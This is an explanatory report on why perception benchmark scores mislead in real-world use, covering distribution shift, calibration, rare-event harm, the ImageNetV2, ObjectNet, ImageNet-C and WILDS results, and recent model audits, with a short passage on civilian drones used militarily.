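# Machine perception outside the laboratory: why benchmark scores mislead, and how to assess risk in civilian and military use

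## What does a perception benchmark measure, and what does it leave out?

Machine perception uses sensors and software to turn raw signals into statements about what is present and where. A car's perception system turns camera frames into "pedestrian, eight metres ahead", and a hospital's turns a scan into "probable tumour". Police forces use machine perception to match faces against lists of wanted people, and armies use it to pick out vehicles from the air. Developers and buyers compare these systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with known correct answers (the ground truth) and a rule for scoring a system's outputs against them.

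Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe MNIST as essentially solved, but they argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance relative to one dataset and one task. Concluding from a score that a system will work on real roads requires further assumptions, which may be false.

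### From a camera frame to a brake command

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 25 miles per hour while a person stands partly in front of the sign. The car's camera records the scene as a grid of colour values. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings tuned on examples, processes the grid and outputs a list of possible objects. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detectors under changed conditions, describes each entry as a box around part of the image, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score.

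Many entries on the raw list are junk with very low scores, so engineers choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. Tracking software links the remaining boxes across frames, and a planner decides whether the car needs to slow down. If it does, a controller applies the brakes.

A mistake early in this chain affects the later steps. If the person hides enough of the sign, its score can drop below the threshold, and the planner then receives no stop sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes two real-world runs of this kind. In the run at 10 miles per hour, the detector identified the sign with high confidence at first, then lost it, and its results were inconsistent from frame to frame. A frame from the run at 25 miles per hour shows the half-hidden sign 13 metres away, a distance the car covers in about 1.2 seconds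 at that speed. If the system needs 0.3 seconds to react, stopping at the sign takes braking of about 6.5 metres per second squared, roughly two-thirds of full emergency braking. Losing the sign for half a second at 60 metres would hardly matter, because the car would still have room to brake gently.

Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, considered perception particularly difficult to test, partly because its errors propagate to planning and control. A typical object-detection benchmark scores the list of bounding boxes but doesn't measure how the rest of the car would have responded to them.

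### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

Developers tune the network on labelled images, the training data, until its outputs match the labels. A large network can memorise those images, so a good result on them proves little. Developers therefore hold back a second set of labelled images, the test data, and score the network on that.

The statistics behind this procedure are simple. Let ℓ be the error on one test image, in the easiest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The measured error is the average of ℓ over the n test images:

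measured error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(output, correct answer)

We ultimately want to know the expected error, which is the average of ℓ over every input the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that are jointly sufficient for treating the measured error as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from one fixed distribution, meaning one population of inputs with stable frequencies, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers implies that the measured error is likely to be close to the expected error.

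Anyone who wants to use the system also needs inputs in the field to come from the same distribution as the training and test data. This is called the same-distribution assumption, and the benchmark procedure doesn't check it. Suppose a company photographs streets in Phoenix in summer and splits the pictures at random into a training set and a test set. The random split makes the test pictures resemble the training pictures, but it doesn't make either set resemble streets in Oslo in January.

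The software can also change between testing and use. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* reported discrepancies between the environment where they develop a system and the one where it runs. They said they addressed these by doing dedicated integration work and shrinking or simplifying the network, then rerunning the simulation tests.

### Counting the errors

The basic metrics all come from one table of counts. Suppose a tester runs a pedestrian detector at a fixed threshold on 10,000 patches cut from street photographs, and 1,000 of the patches show a pedestrian.

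| | Flag | No flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No pedestrian | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of real targets that the system detects: 900 / 1,000, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags: 180 / 9,000, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct: 900 / 1,080, or about 83%. Unlike the other two, it also depends on how common pedestrians are among the patches.

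Plain accuracy here is 97.2%, higher than the recall of 90%, but a detector that never flagged anything would still get 90% accuracy on these patches. The false positive rate is also hard to use for detectors that search whole images, because the number of places where a pedestrian could be but isn't has no natural limit. Researchers often report false alarms per image instead.

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the 1,080 flags in the table had an average score of 0.95, the detector would be overconfident, since only 83% of them are correct. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a real example, in which a network that recognised vehicles in images gave scores too close to zero and one. A well-calibrated model can also become miscalibrated when conditions change.

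Calibration matters because someone has to set the threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, make the choice explicit. Let λ be the number of false alarms an operator would accept to avoid one missed object, and let p be the probability that a given box is real. Keeping the box has an expected loss of 1 − p, and dropping it has an expected loss of λp, so the operator should keep it whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ). An operator who would accept nine false alarms per avoided miss should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. If the stated p is wrong, so is the decision. A threshold that suits one set of conditions also may not suit another. Taylor and colleagues set one on clear days, allowing 20% of objects to be missed, and it missed 28–36% at night.

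Researchers usually report a different number for object detectors, mean average precision (mAP). For each object class, they count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough, plot precision against recall as they lower the confidence threshold, and take the area under the curve. mAP is the average of these areas over all classes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines the common variant mAP@50, in which the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together.

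This is a reasonable way to rank detectors in general, but it leaves out information a user needs. Taylor and colleagues point out that mAP combines results from many thresholds, so it does not directly give the miss rate at the one threshold the car will use. It also ignores the consequences of an error. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) note that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall by as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

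Rankings on one benchmark can also fail to hold on another. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) compared detectors on COCO, a standard collection of labelled images, and on many smaller, more varied datasets. The detector YOLOv11 beat its predecessor YOLOv8 on COCO but performed about the same on the varied sets. Other results depend on how the researchers set up the test. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) examined benchmarks for vehicles that share sensor data with each other and with roadside units, and found that the conclusions on real data depended on which defensible measurement choices researchers made. Studies in that field differ in the object classes they count, the detection range and the make-up of the test set.

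### Why an average hides rare failures

Suppose that 99.9% of the scenes a car meets are ordinary, and that its detector errs on 1% of them. The remaining 0.1% are unusual, perhaps an overturned lorry or a person in a bulky costume, and the detector errs on 60% of those. The overall error rate is

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.01059, or about 1.06%.

A detector that handled the unusual scenes as well as the ordinary ones would have an error rate of 1.00%. Nobody would notice the difference on a leaderboard, because a random test set of 5,000 images would contain about five unusual scenes, and chance alone typically moves a 1% error rate on a set that size by about 0.14 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the detectors.

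Harm can be distributed quite differently from error. For a system that meets several kinds of condition,

expected harm = Σ (frequency of the condition × error rate in it × harm per error),

where the sum runs over all the conditions. Give an ordinary error a harm of 1 and an error in an unusual scene a harm of 100:

| Condition | Frequency | Error rate | Harm per error | Expected harm per scene |
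| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Unusual | 0.001 | 0.60 | 100 | 0.060 |

The unusual scenes now account for about 86% of the harm. The figure of 100 is invented, but with these frequencies and error rates, unusual scenes account for most of the harm once an error there is about 17 times as bad as an ordinary one. If engineers then halve the error rate on ordinary scenes, the overall error rate drops from 1.06% to 0.56%, which would look like a large improvement, but expected harm falls by only 7%.

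Real figures for harm per error are hard to find. As a partial substitute, Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. In their data, one phantom object lasted for 19 seconds about 20 metres ahead of the car, and they estimated that it would have caused a total needless speed loss of 7.2 metres per second. In another case, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, which would have required peak braking of 2.4 metres per second squared. Across two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. This supports the idea that a minority of errors matters most, but the percentages are not an estimate of crashes, because the thresholds were judgement calls and the recordings had no planner that could respond to the errors.

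The formula covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list, and the error rate is hardest to measure for rare conditions. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a database of 400,000 objects to map where cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) succeed and fail. Even in a database that large, rare categories and conditions appeared too few times to support rules of their own.

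### The population behind a score

A benchmark score is a claim about a population of inputs, and the claim is incomplete unless that population is specified. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the population for a deployed system is the inputs it meets in use, so the claim should include the conditions of use. The same concern applies to AI systems generally. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy over the wider universe of similar items. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results before deployment and performance in the real world. These last two works concern language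 models and other general-purpose AI, so they show that the problem is widespread but don't measure its size in perception.

Engineers define the population by listing operating conditions: the places, weather, sensors, users and tasks for which they or a regulator approve the system. In driving, these conditions are called the "operational design domain", and the vocabulary entry in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes limits on environment, geography and time of day. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must also detect when its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. A benchmark score for the detector doesn't show whether the vehicle can do that. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require much broader evidence. According to UN News'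 *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring performance after deployment.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish several causes, which can reinforce one another. Fog or a new sensor may change how the images look. The mix of objects may change, since one city has more pedestrians than another. The surroundings may also change, so that objects appear at different scales, closer together or hidden more often.

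A rare event is a situation so infrequent that ordinary test data contain few or no examples of it. It can occur without a distribution shift, since an overturned lorry can belong to the same population that the test set came from and still be missing from the sample. A distribution shift can also involve common conditions. Night is common, but it is a large shift for a detector whose makers tested it only by day. Collecting more data of the same kind will eventually yield examples of a rare event, but it won't cover conditions that the collection excludes, such as night in a set of daytime images.

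In arms control and export control, dual use usually means that the same technology suits both civilian and military purposes, according to Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. A broader meaning includes any harmful use that the developers did not intend. Their example from perception is the commercial drone, which increasingly comes with software that identifies and tracks people and objects. The drone maker DJI has declared its opposition to weaponising its products, yet combatants have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. Moving a drone from civilian to military use can change every term in the expected-harm formula, even if the software stays the same. Smoke and camouflage become common, which changes the error rates, and losing track of a person can contribute to a death, where in civilian use it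 might only have spoiled a video.

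## How much accuracy is lost when test conditions change?

To measure the effect of a distribution shift, researchers compare the same models' accuracy on two test sets, one that resembles the training data and one that doesn't. Most of the classic results date from 2019 to 2021 and concern image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. Models have improved a lot since then, and some of the accuracy gaps that worried researchers in 2019 have nearly closed.

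### The 2019 replication of ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main test for classifiers in the 2010s. CIFAR-10, with tiny images in ten classes, was an alternative that took less computation. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, so a good score might have reflected the quirks of those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by building new test sets with the original methods in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

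For ImageNet, the researchers took pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, choosing ones uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the researchers then removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the same source as the original, and two graduate students on the team labelled them.

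If old and new images had come from the same distribution, each model would have scored about the same on both. Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. PNASNet, the best ImageNet model in the study, dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed, though. PNASNet went from first place to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. A simple formula predicted most of the new ImageNet scores:

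new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in measured error into three parts. Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, D and D′ the populations behind them, and L the error on each:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The leading explanation for the 11-point drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set is that its images come from a different population than the old ones. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large, because with 10,000 images it should rarely exceed one percentage point. Another possible cause is years of tuning on the same test images. If that were the main problem, recent models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had had longer to adapt them. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet set came with about 1.1 points on the new one,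 and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Tuning could still have inflated every model's old score by the same amount, which this experiment can't rule out.

That difference seems to have come from how the researchers picked images. They recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who had selected it for its class, and built three versions of the new ImageNet test set:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
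| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the frequencies in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The drops reported above come from the first version, which most closely matches the original set's average of 0.71. All three versions contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same classes, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (then the dominant type of image model) that came after AlexNet, so a choice about data cleaning changed accuracy as much as six years of research did. The new images don't seem to be harder for people. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, human accuracy did not differ significantly between the old images and the new ones that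 models misclassified most often.

### ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and WILDS

The replication tried to keep conditions the same. Three other benchmarks from those years changed them deliberately.

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to remove cues that make objects in web photographs easy to recognize. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong, and a model can exploit these habits. The team paid workers to photograph household objects at home, and an app randomly assigned the object's rotation, the room and the camera angle. According to MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*, they discarded half of the submissions, partly because some workers tried to help by putting the object on a white background or adding a label. The finished set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

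On those 113 classes, leading models of 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. MIT CSAIL reports a fall from as high as 97% to 50–55%. These must be top-five scores, since the best top-one scores on ImageNet were then about 83%. Top-five scoring counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Training on half of the ObjectNet images and testing on the other half helped only slightly.

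Critics disputed the cause of the drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objected that the team had given cluttered scenes to models designed to name one object, instead of first cropping each picture to the object. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites a finding by Borji that the drop is substantially smaller when models classify the object in isolation. So part of the 40 to 45 point drop came from the surroundings rather than from odd angles. Users with cluttered scenes still lose that accuracy, but they need a different fix.

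ImageNet-C takes existing ImageNet photographs and damages them with software. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 types of damage, including noise, motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. (Low-quality face images in police searches suffer from several of the same defects.) For each type, they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by AlexNet's total:

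corruption error = Σ (model's error at each level) / Σ (AlexNet's error at each level)

The mean corruption error is a model's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 types of damage and multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7. Its error rate on undamaged images was 23.9%, which is 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%, but on damaged images its error was only 23% lower on average. Its score also depended on the type of damage, at 57 for changes in brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much each model deteriorated from its own score on undamaged images, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

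The third benchmark, *WILDS*, uses shifts from actual applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled its ten datasets with specialists in each field. Six of the datasets consist of images, and the table shows scores for five of them, in per cent.

| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour in a tissue sample (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
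| Animal species in an automatic photo (iWildCam) | Camera and site | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in a field (GlobalWheat) | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in a satellite image (FMoW) | Year; worst region counted | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Genetic change in a cell image (RxRx1) | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |

The scores are accuracies except for iWildCam's, which is an average over species of a measure that combines precision and recall.

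Comparing a model's accuracy before and after a shift in conditions can overstate the loss caused by the shift, because the new images may be harder for any model. If wheat grows more densely in the new region, for example, individual heads would be harder to detect even for a model trained on local pictures. For wheat, satellite and cell images, Koh and colleagues therefore tested two models on the same new images, one whose training included similar images and one whose training did not. The gaps in those rows are good estimates of the accuracy lost to the shift itself. The tumour and wildlife rows compare results on different images. This matters less for wildlife, where the researchers divided hundreds of camera sites at random, than for tumours, where the test covers a single new hospital.

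WILDS also doesn't measure how often shifts do damage, because a dataset had to show a large drop in performance to be included. Koh and colleagues list several realistic shifts that they left out because performance hardly fell, including object recognition for driving in new locations. Training methods designed for shifted data didn't help much at the time. On the tumour task, three of them scored between 59.5% and 68.4% at the new hospital, all below the 70.3% from ordinary training.

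### Accuracy on the line

The formula from the ImageNet replication suggested that a model's standard score might predict its shifted score even when the two differ widely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy under a shift against its accuracy on the usual test set, and used R² to measure how closely the points followed a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

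The linear fit had an R² of 0.996 across 219 models for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour matching fell on the same lines as neural networks, and changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. The fit was looser for wildlife camera images, with an R² of 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

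Recht and colleagues offer a toy model of why such a line might appear. Give every image a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

A new test set changes μ and σ but not each model's skill. The new scores are therefore a linear function of the old ones on the probit scale, which applies the inverse of Φ to every accuracy and which Miller and colleagues also used for their plots. Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation, but it shows that the line depends on roughly the same images being hard for all the models. If one model does poorly on blurred images and another on unusual backgrounds, a single skill number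 can't describe them both.

The line also gives researchers a fairer way to judge methods that are supposed to make a model robust. A better model will usually do better under a shift anyway, so a higher shifted score proves little about the method. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as the accuracy under shift minus the accuracy predicted from the standard score:

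effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(standard accuracy)

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. As an example, take the 2019 ImageNet formula as β and compare two invented models:

| | Standard accuracy | Predicted on new images | Actual on new images | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 76.0 | 1.11 × 76.0 − 20.2 = 64.2 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Model B | 82.0 | 1.11 × 82.0 − 20.2 = 70.8 | 70.0 | −0.8 |

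Researchers would want to know how Model A was built, because it is more accurate on the new images than predicted. Model B is still the better choice for labeling those images, because it gets three more in every hundred right than Model A does.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that few had any effective robustness to natural shifts, meaning accuracy above what their standard ImageNet scores predicted. Robustness to synthetic image damage, such as that in ImageNet-C, was at best a weak guide to robustness on unmodified photographs. Models trained to resist deliberate manipulation exceeded their predicted accuracy on difficult video frames, by 6.7 points on average in one dataset, but the training had lowered their accuracy so much that they still scored 8.5 points below comparable ordinary models there. The main exception was training on larger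 and more varied data, which gave several models one to two points of effective robustness, although another model, trained on 300 million images, gained none.

The linear relation fails most clearly on the tumour images in WILDS. Miller and colleagues trained many models on tissue from one group of hospitals and tested them on tissue from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor starting from a network trained on ImageNet removed the spread. Artificially varying the training images reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals didn't determine how the models would perform elsewhere, a problem that researchers call underspecification.

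The relation also failed to hold for some forms of random noise on CIFAR-10 images. A buyer can't tell from the standard score alone whether a particular shift will affect accuracy as the new ImageNet photographs did or as the new hospital did.

### Scores since 2025

By 2025 the largest vision models had learned from billions of images, and their scores on the old tests were very different from those of earlier models. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model with seven billion adjustable settings that learns from images without labels. To test it, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs using ImageNet's training images, and they did the same for rival models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model that learns to match images with text. It can be tested "zero-shot", by comparing a picture with written class names, without any training on ImageNet.

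| Model and method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet (113 classes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3, fitted classifier | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2, fitted classifier | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder, fitted classifier | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 |

The ObjectNet gap of 40 to 45 points has shrunk to about 10 for models with a fitted classifier. In the zero-shot test, the model scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This doesn't mean odd angles are easier than normal ones, since choosing among 113 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. The last two rows concern the same network. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet photographs raised its ImageNet score by about four points, but its ObjectNet score was eight points lower. Differences in how the two teams ran the test may account for some of this, but the same result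 would be expected if the classifier had learned patterns specific to ImageNet.

The loss on ImageNetV2 has shrunk less. It was 10.7 points for PNASNet and is still between 5 and 8 points for the models in the table. The 2019 formula predicts 77.9% for DINOv3, so DINOv3's effective robustness would be 3.5 points. However, the formula is based on models that scored no more than 83%, and it would predict only 90.8% even for a perfect model. A line through the scores of AlexNet and PNASNet on the probit scale predicts 79.4% for DINOv3, which leaves an advantage of 2.0 points. The improvement looks real on either calculation, but its size depends on how one extends the line.

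*DINOv3* reports an error of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, a set of synthetically damaged images. If that is the usual mean corruption error, it is about a quarter of ResNet-50's 76.7. Object detection shows a similar improvement. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 65.6 mAP on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. Its effective robustness was 36.8 points, meaning the trend for ordinary detectors would have predicted a COCO-O score of only about 30.

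The same tables also show weaker results. *Perception Encoder* gives a zero-shot score of 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes, including the 200 that ImageNet lacks, which is nine points lower than on the usual subset. The score was 62.3% on Dollar Street, a set of pictures from under-represented populations, and 41.1% on iNaturalist, which has 2,101 finely divided classes of plants and animals. DINOv3 reached 89.8% on a later edition of iNaturalist when trained with labelled examples, so the low zero-shot score probably has more to do with linking species to their names than with telling them apart.

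Small models have also gained less than large ones. The smallest Perception Encoder, with about a twentieth of the largest one's parameters, is 7 points behind it on ImageNet, 16 behind on ObjectNet and 30 behind on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an older network got wrong. This matters because cars and drones have limited computing power. *In the Driver's Seat* reports that driving companies said they shrink their networks before installing them. A buyer who reads that the ObjectNet gap has closed should ask what size of model was tested.

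The progress fits the earlier finding that only varied training data helped. It also makes these tests harder to interpret. Billions of web images probably include chairs on their sides, so ObjectNet may no longer be much of a shift for a model trained on them. A new hospital's staining method or a thermal camera on a drone might still be a substantial shift.

### Audits and weather tests in 2026

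Several studies in 2026 looked for conditions that still cause models to make mistakes. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models that combine vision and language. Their tests included photographs of objects with a misleading word stuck on them, artificial animal pictures generated from prompts optimised to cause mistakes, and the ImageNet-A benchmark. SigLIP 2 held up best overall, while CLIP, an older and widely used model, lost a lot of accuracy. Versions of CLIP with extra training against manipulated pixels did even worse on some tests, scoring 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on the mislabelled objects. Buyers should therefore ask which kinds of change a "robust" model can handle. Jia and colleagues searched for hard cases, so their percentages are not estimates of how often such a model fails in ordinary use.

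A drop in average accuracy also doesn't show what happens to individual images. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 pictures right, but only 760 when they are photographed again through a dirty lens. It may have made 40 new mistakes, or 140 new mistakes while correcting 100 old ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks each image before and after the change. This also reveals losses that don't affect accuracy. If a system only acts on answers with at least 80% confidence, and its confidence in a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same but the system no longer acts on that answer.

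Wei and colleagues compared 44 classifiers on pictures that a camera had recaptured from a screen or a print. Accuracy varied widely with the capture conditions. They called conditions "mild" if the models' average accuracy was at least 40%, and "extreme" if it was below 20%. They also tested whether easily generated synthetic damage could predict which pictures would fail when recaptured. In mild conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest by this method contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints. The 20% ranked riskiest by the model's confidence in the clean version contained 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would contain about 20%. Synthetic damage is thus useful for choosing which pictures to test first, even though it was a poor guide to which model is most robust to natural shifts.

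Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, tested four object detectors under simulated fog, rain, snow, darkness, excess brightness, lens flare and shadow. They started from a clear image and increased the intensity until the detector first failed, then averaged these failure points. On a scale where 100% is the worst weather the software can produce, Faster R-CNN failed at 71.9% on average and the YOLO detectors at 43%. YOLO models are popular because they are fast, so a car maker may have to trade some tolerance of bad weather for speed. Training on simulated weather made the detectors more robust up to a point, but more of it then made them less robust.

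An operator can't use these percentages to decide when to stop driving, because a fog setting of 43% doesn't correspond to a known visibility in metres. Pettersen and Zhu also acknowledge doubts about whether digital rain affects an image the way real rain affects a sensor. A miss rate at a fixed threshold, like the one Taylor and colleagues measured at night, is closer to what an operator needs.

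### Ranking models and predicting their error rates

So far, the best-supported use of benchmarks is to choose between models. Newer classifiers that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on new photographs. The same pattern held for satellite images and, more loosely, for wildlife camera images. Someone with no data of their own could reasonably start with the top models on a relevant leaderboard.

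Even the ranking of models may not hold when the mix of cases changes. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked openly available vision-language models whether a given object was in a picture. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. Across 18 models, the ranking on random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by false sightings of suggested objects (the rank correlation was −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order). On test sets dominated by suggested objects, the model that led a standard benchmark for such false sightings trailed the best model by 3 to 21 points on average, depending on the source of the images.

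An inspector using such a model to check for missing safety equipment would face this problem, because a building site suggests helmets whether or not anyone is wearing one. Mohammad and Younis therefore measured how strongly each model relied on the scene, and combined that with an estimate of how often the scene would mislead. In tests on two new image collections where 80% of questions were misleading, choosing a model this way cut the error rate from 30.4% to 18.8%. It didn't help on a third collection, although they had predicted it would.

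Predicting a model's error rate is harder than ranking models. The line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy is known only because someone collected and labelled ImageNetV2, and a hospital or police force can't assume the same slope for its own images. It needs some labelled cases of its own, though this needn't be expensive if the question is about average accuracy. With 400 representative local cases, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about three points. That is easily enough to distinguish two tumour classifiers with identical benchmark scores if one stays at 95% accuracy in a new hospital and the other falls to 50%.

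## Why does a high score fail to carry over to the field?

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the images look different, because the disease is rarer there, or because the doctors use the diagnosis differently. Other causes lie in the model, in the test that produced the high score, or in the equipment around the model. All these causes need different fixes, and more training data helps with only some of them. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers can often run one model on data from several hospitals.

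### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label, such as "pneumonia". The frequency of each combination can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

For an image x and a label y, P(x) is how often the image occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the image. P(y) is how common the label is, and P(x | y) describes what images with that label look like. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana, and its data contain an example of each kind of shift.

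| Where the shift is | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the inputs | P(x) | P(y \| x) | Mount Sinai's emergency department used another maker's scanners than its wards, and its stored images had black and white reversed |
| In how common each class is | P(y) | P(x \| y) | 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2% of NIH's |
| In what a label means | P(y \| x) | P(x) | Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at NIH |

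Real shifts are usually mixtures, as they were here. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates probably came from the looser labels.

Engineers can detect an input shift without labels by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. Zech and colleagues' classifier recognised the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. This shows that the images differ, but someone still has to label a sample to find out whether the difference harms the model's performance. More varied training data has the best record as a remedy, and it was also the main thing that helped models on new versions of ImageNet.

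A change in how common the disease is also changes P(y | x), but Bayes' rule predicts by how much. With odds defined as the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease,

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds at the old prevalence)

Suppose an X-ray has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai. If the hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia is, the same X-ray would have about a 2.3% chance at NIH. A hospital can correct for this difference using a count of confirmed cases, without retraining the model. It would still need the count with a larger model, because a single image doesn't show how common a disease is.

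A change in what a label means is harder to notice, because both hospitals write "pneumonia" in the record. Doctors from both hospitals can find it by labeling the same images and checking whether they disagree in a consistent direction. Neither more data with the old labels nor a larger model trained on them will help.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the test data but not in the field. The doctoral thesis *Why Machine Learning Models Fail* (Michaelis, 2024) describes shortcut learning as exploiting a mismatch between a benchmark and the ability it is meant to measure.

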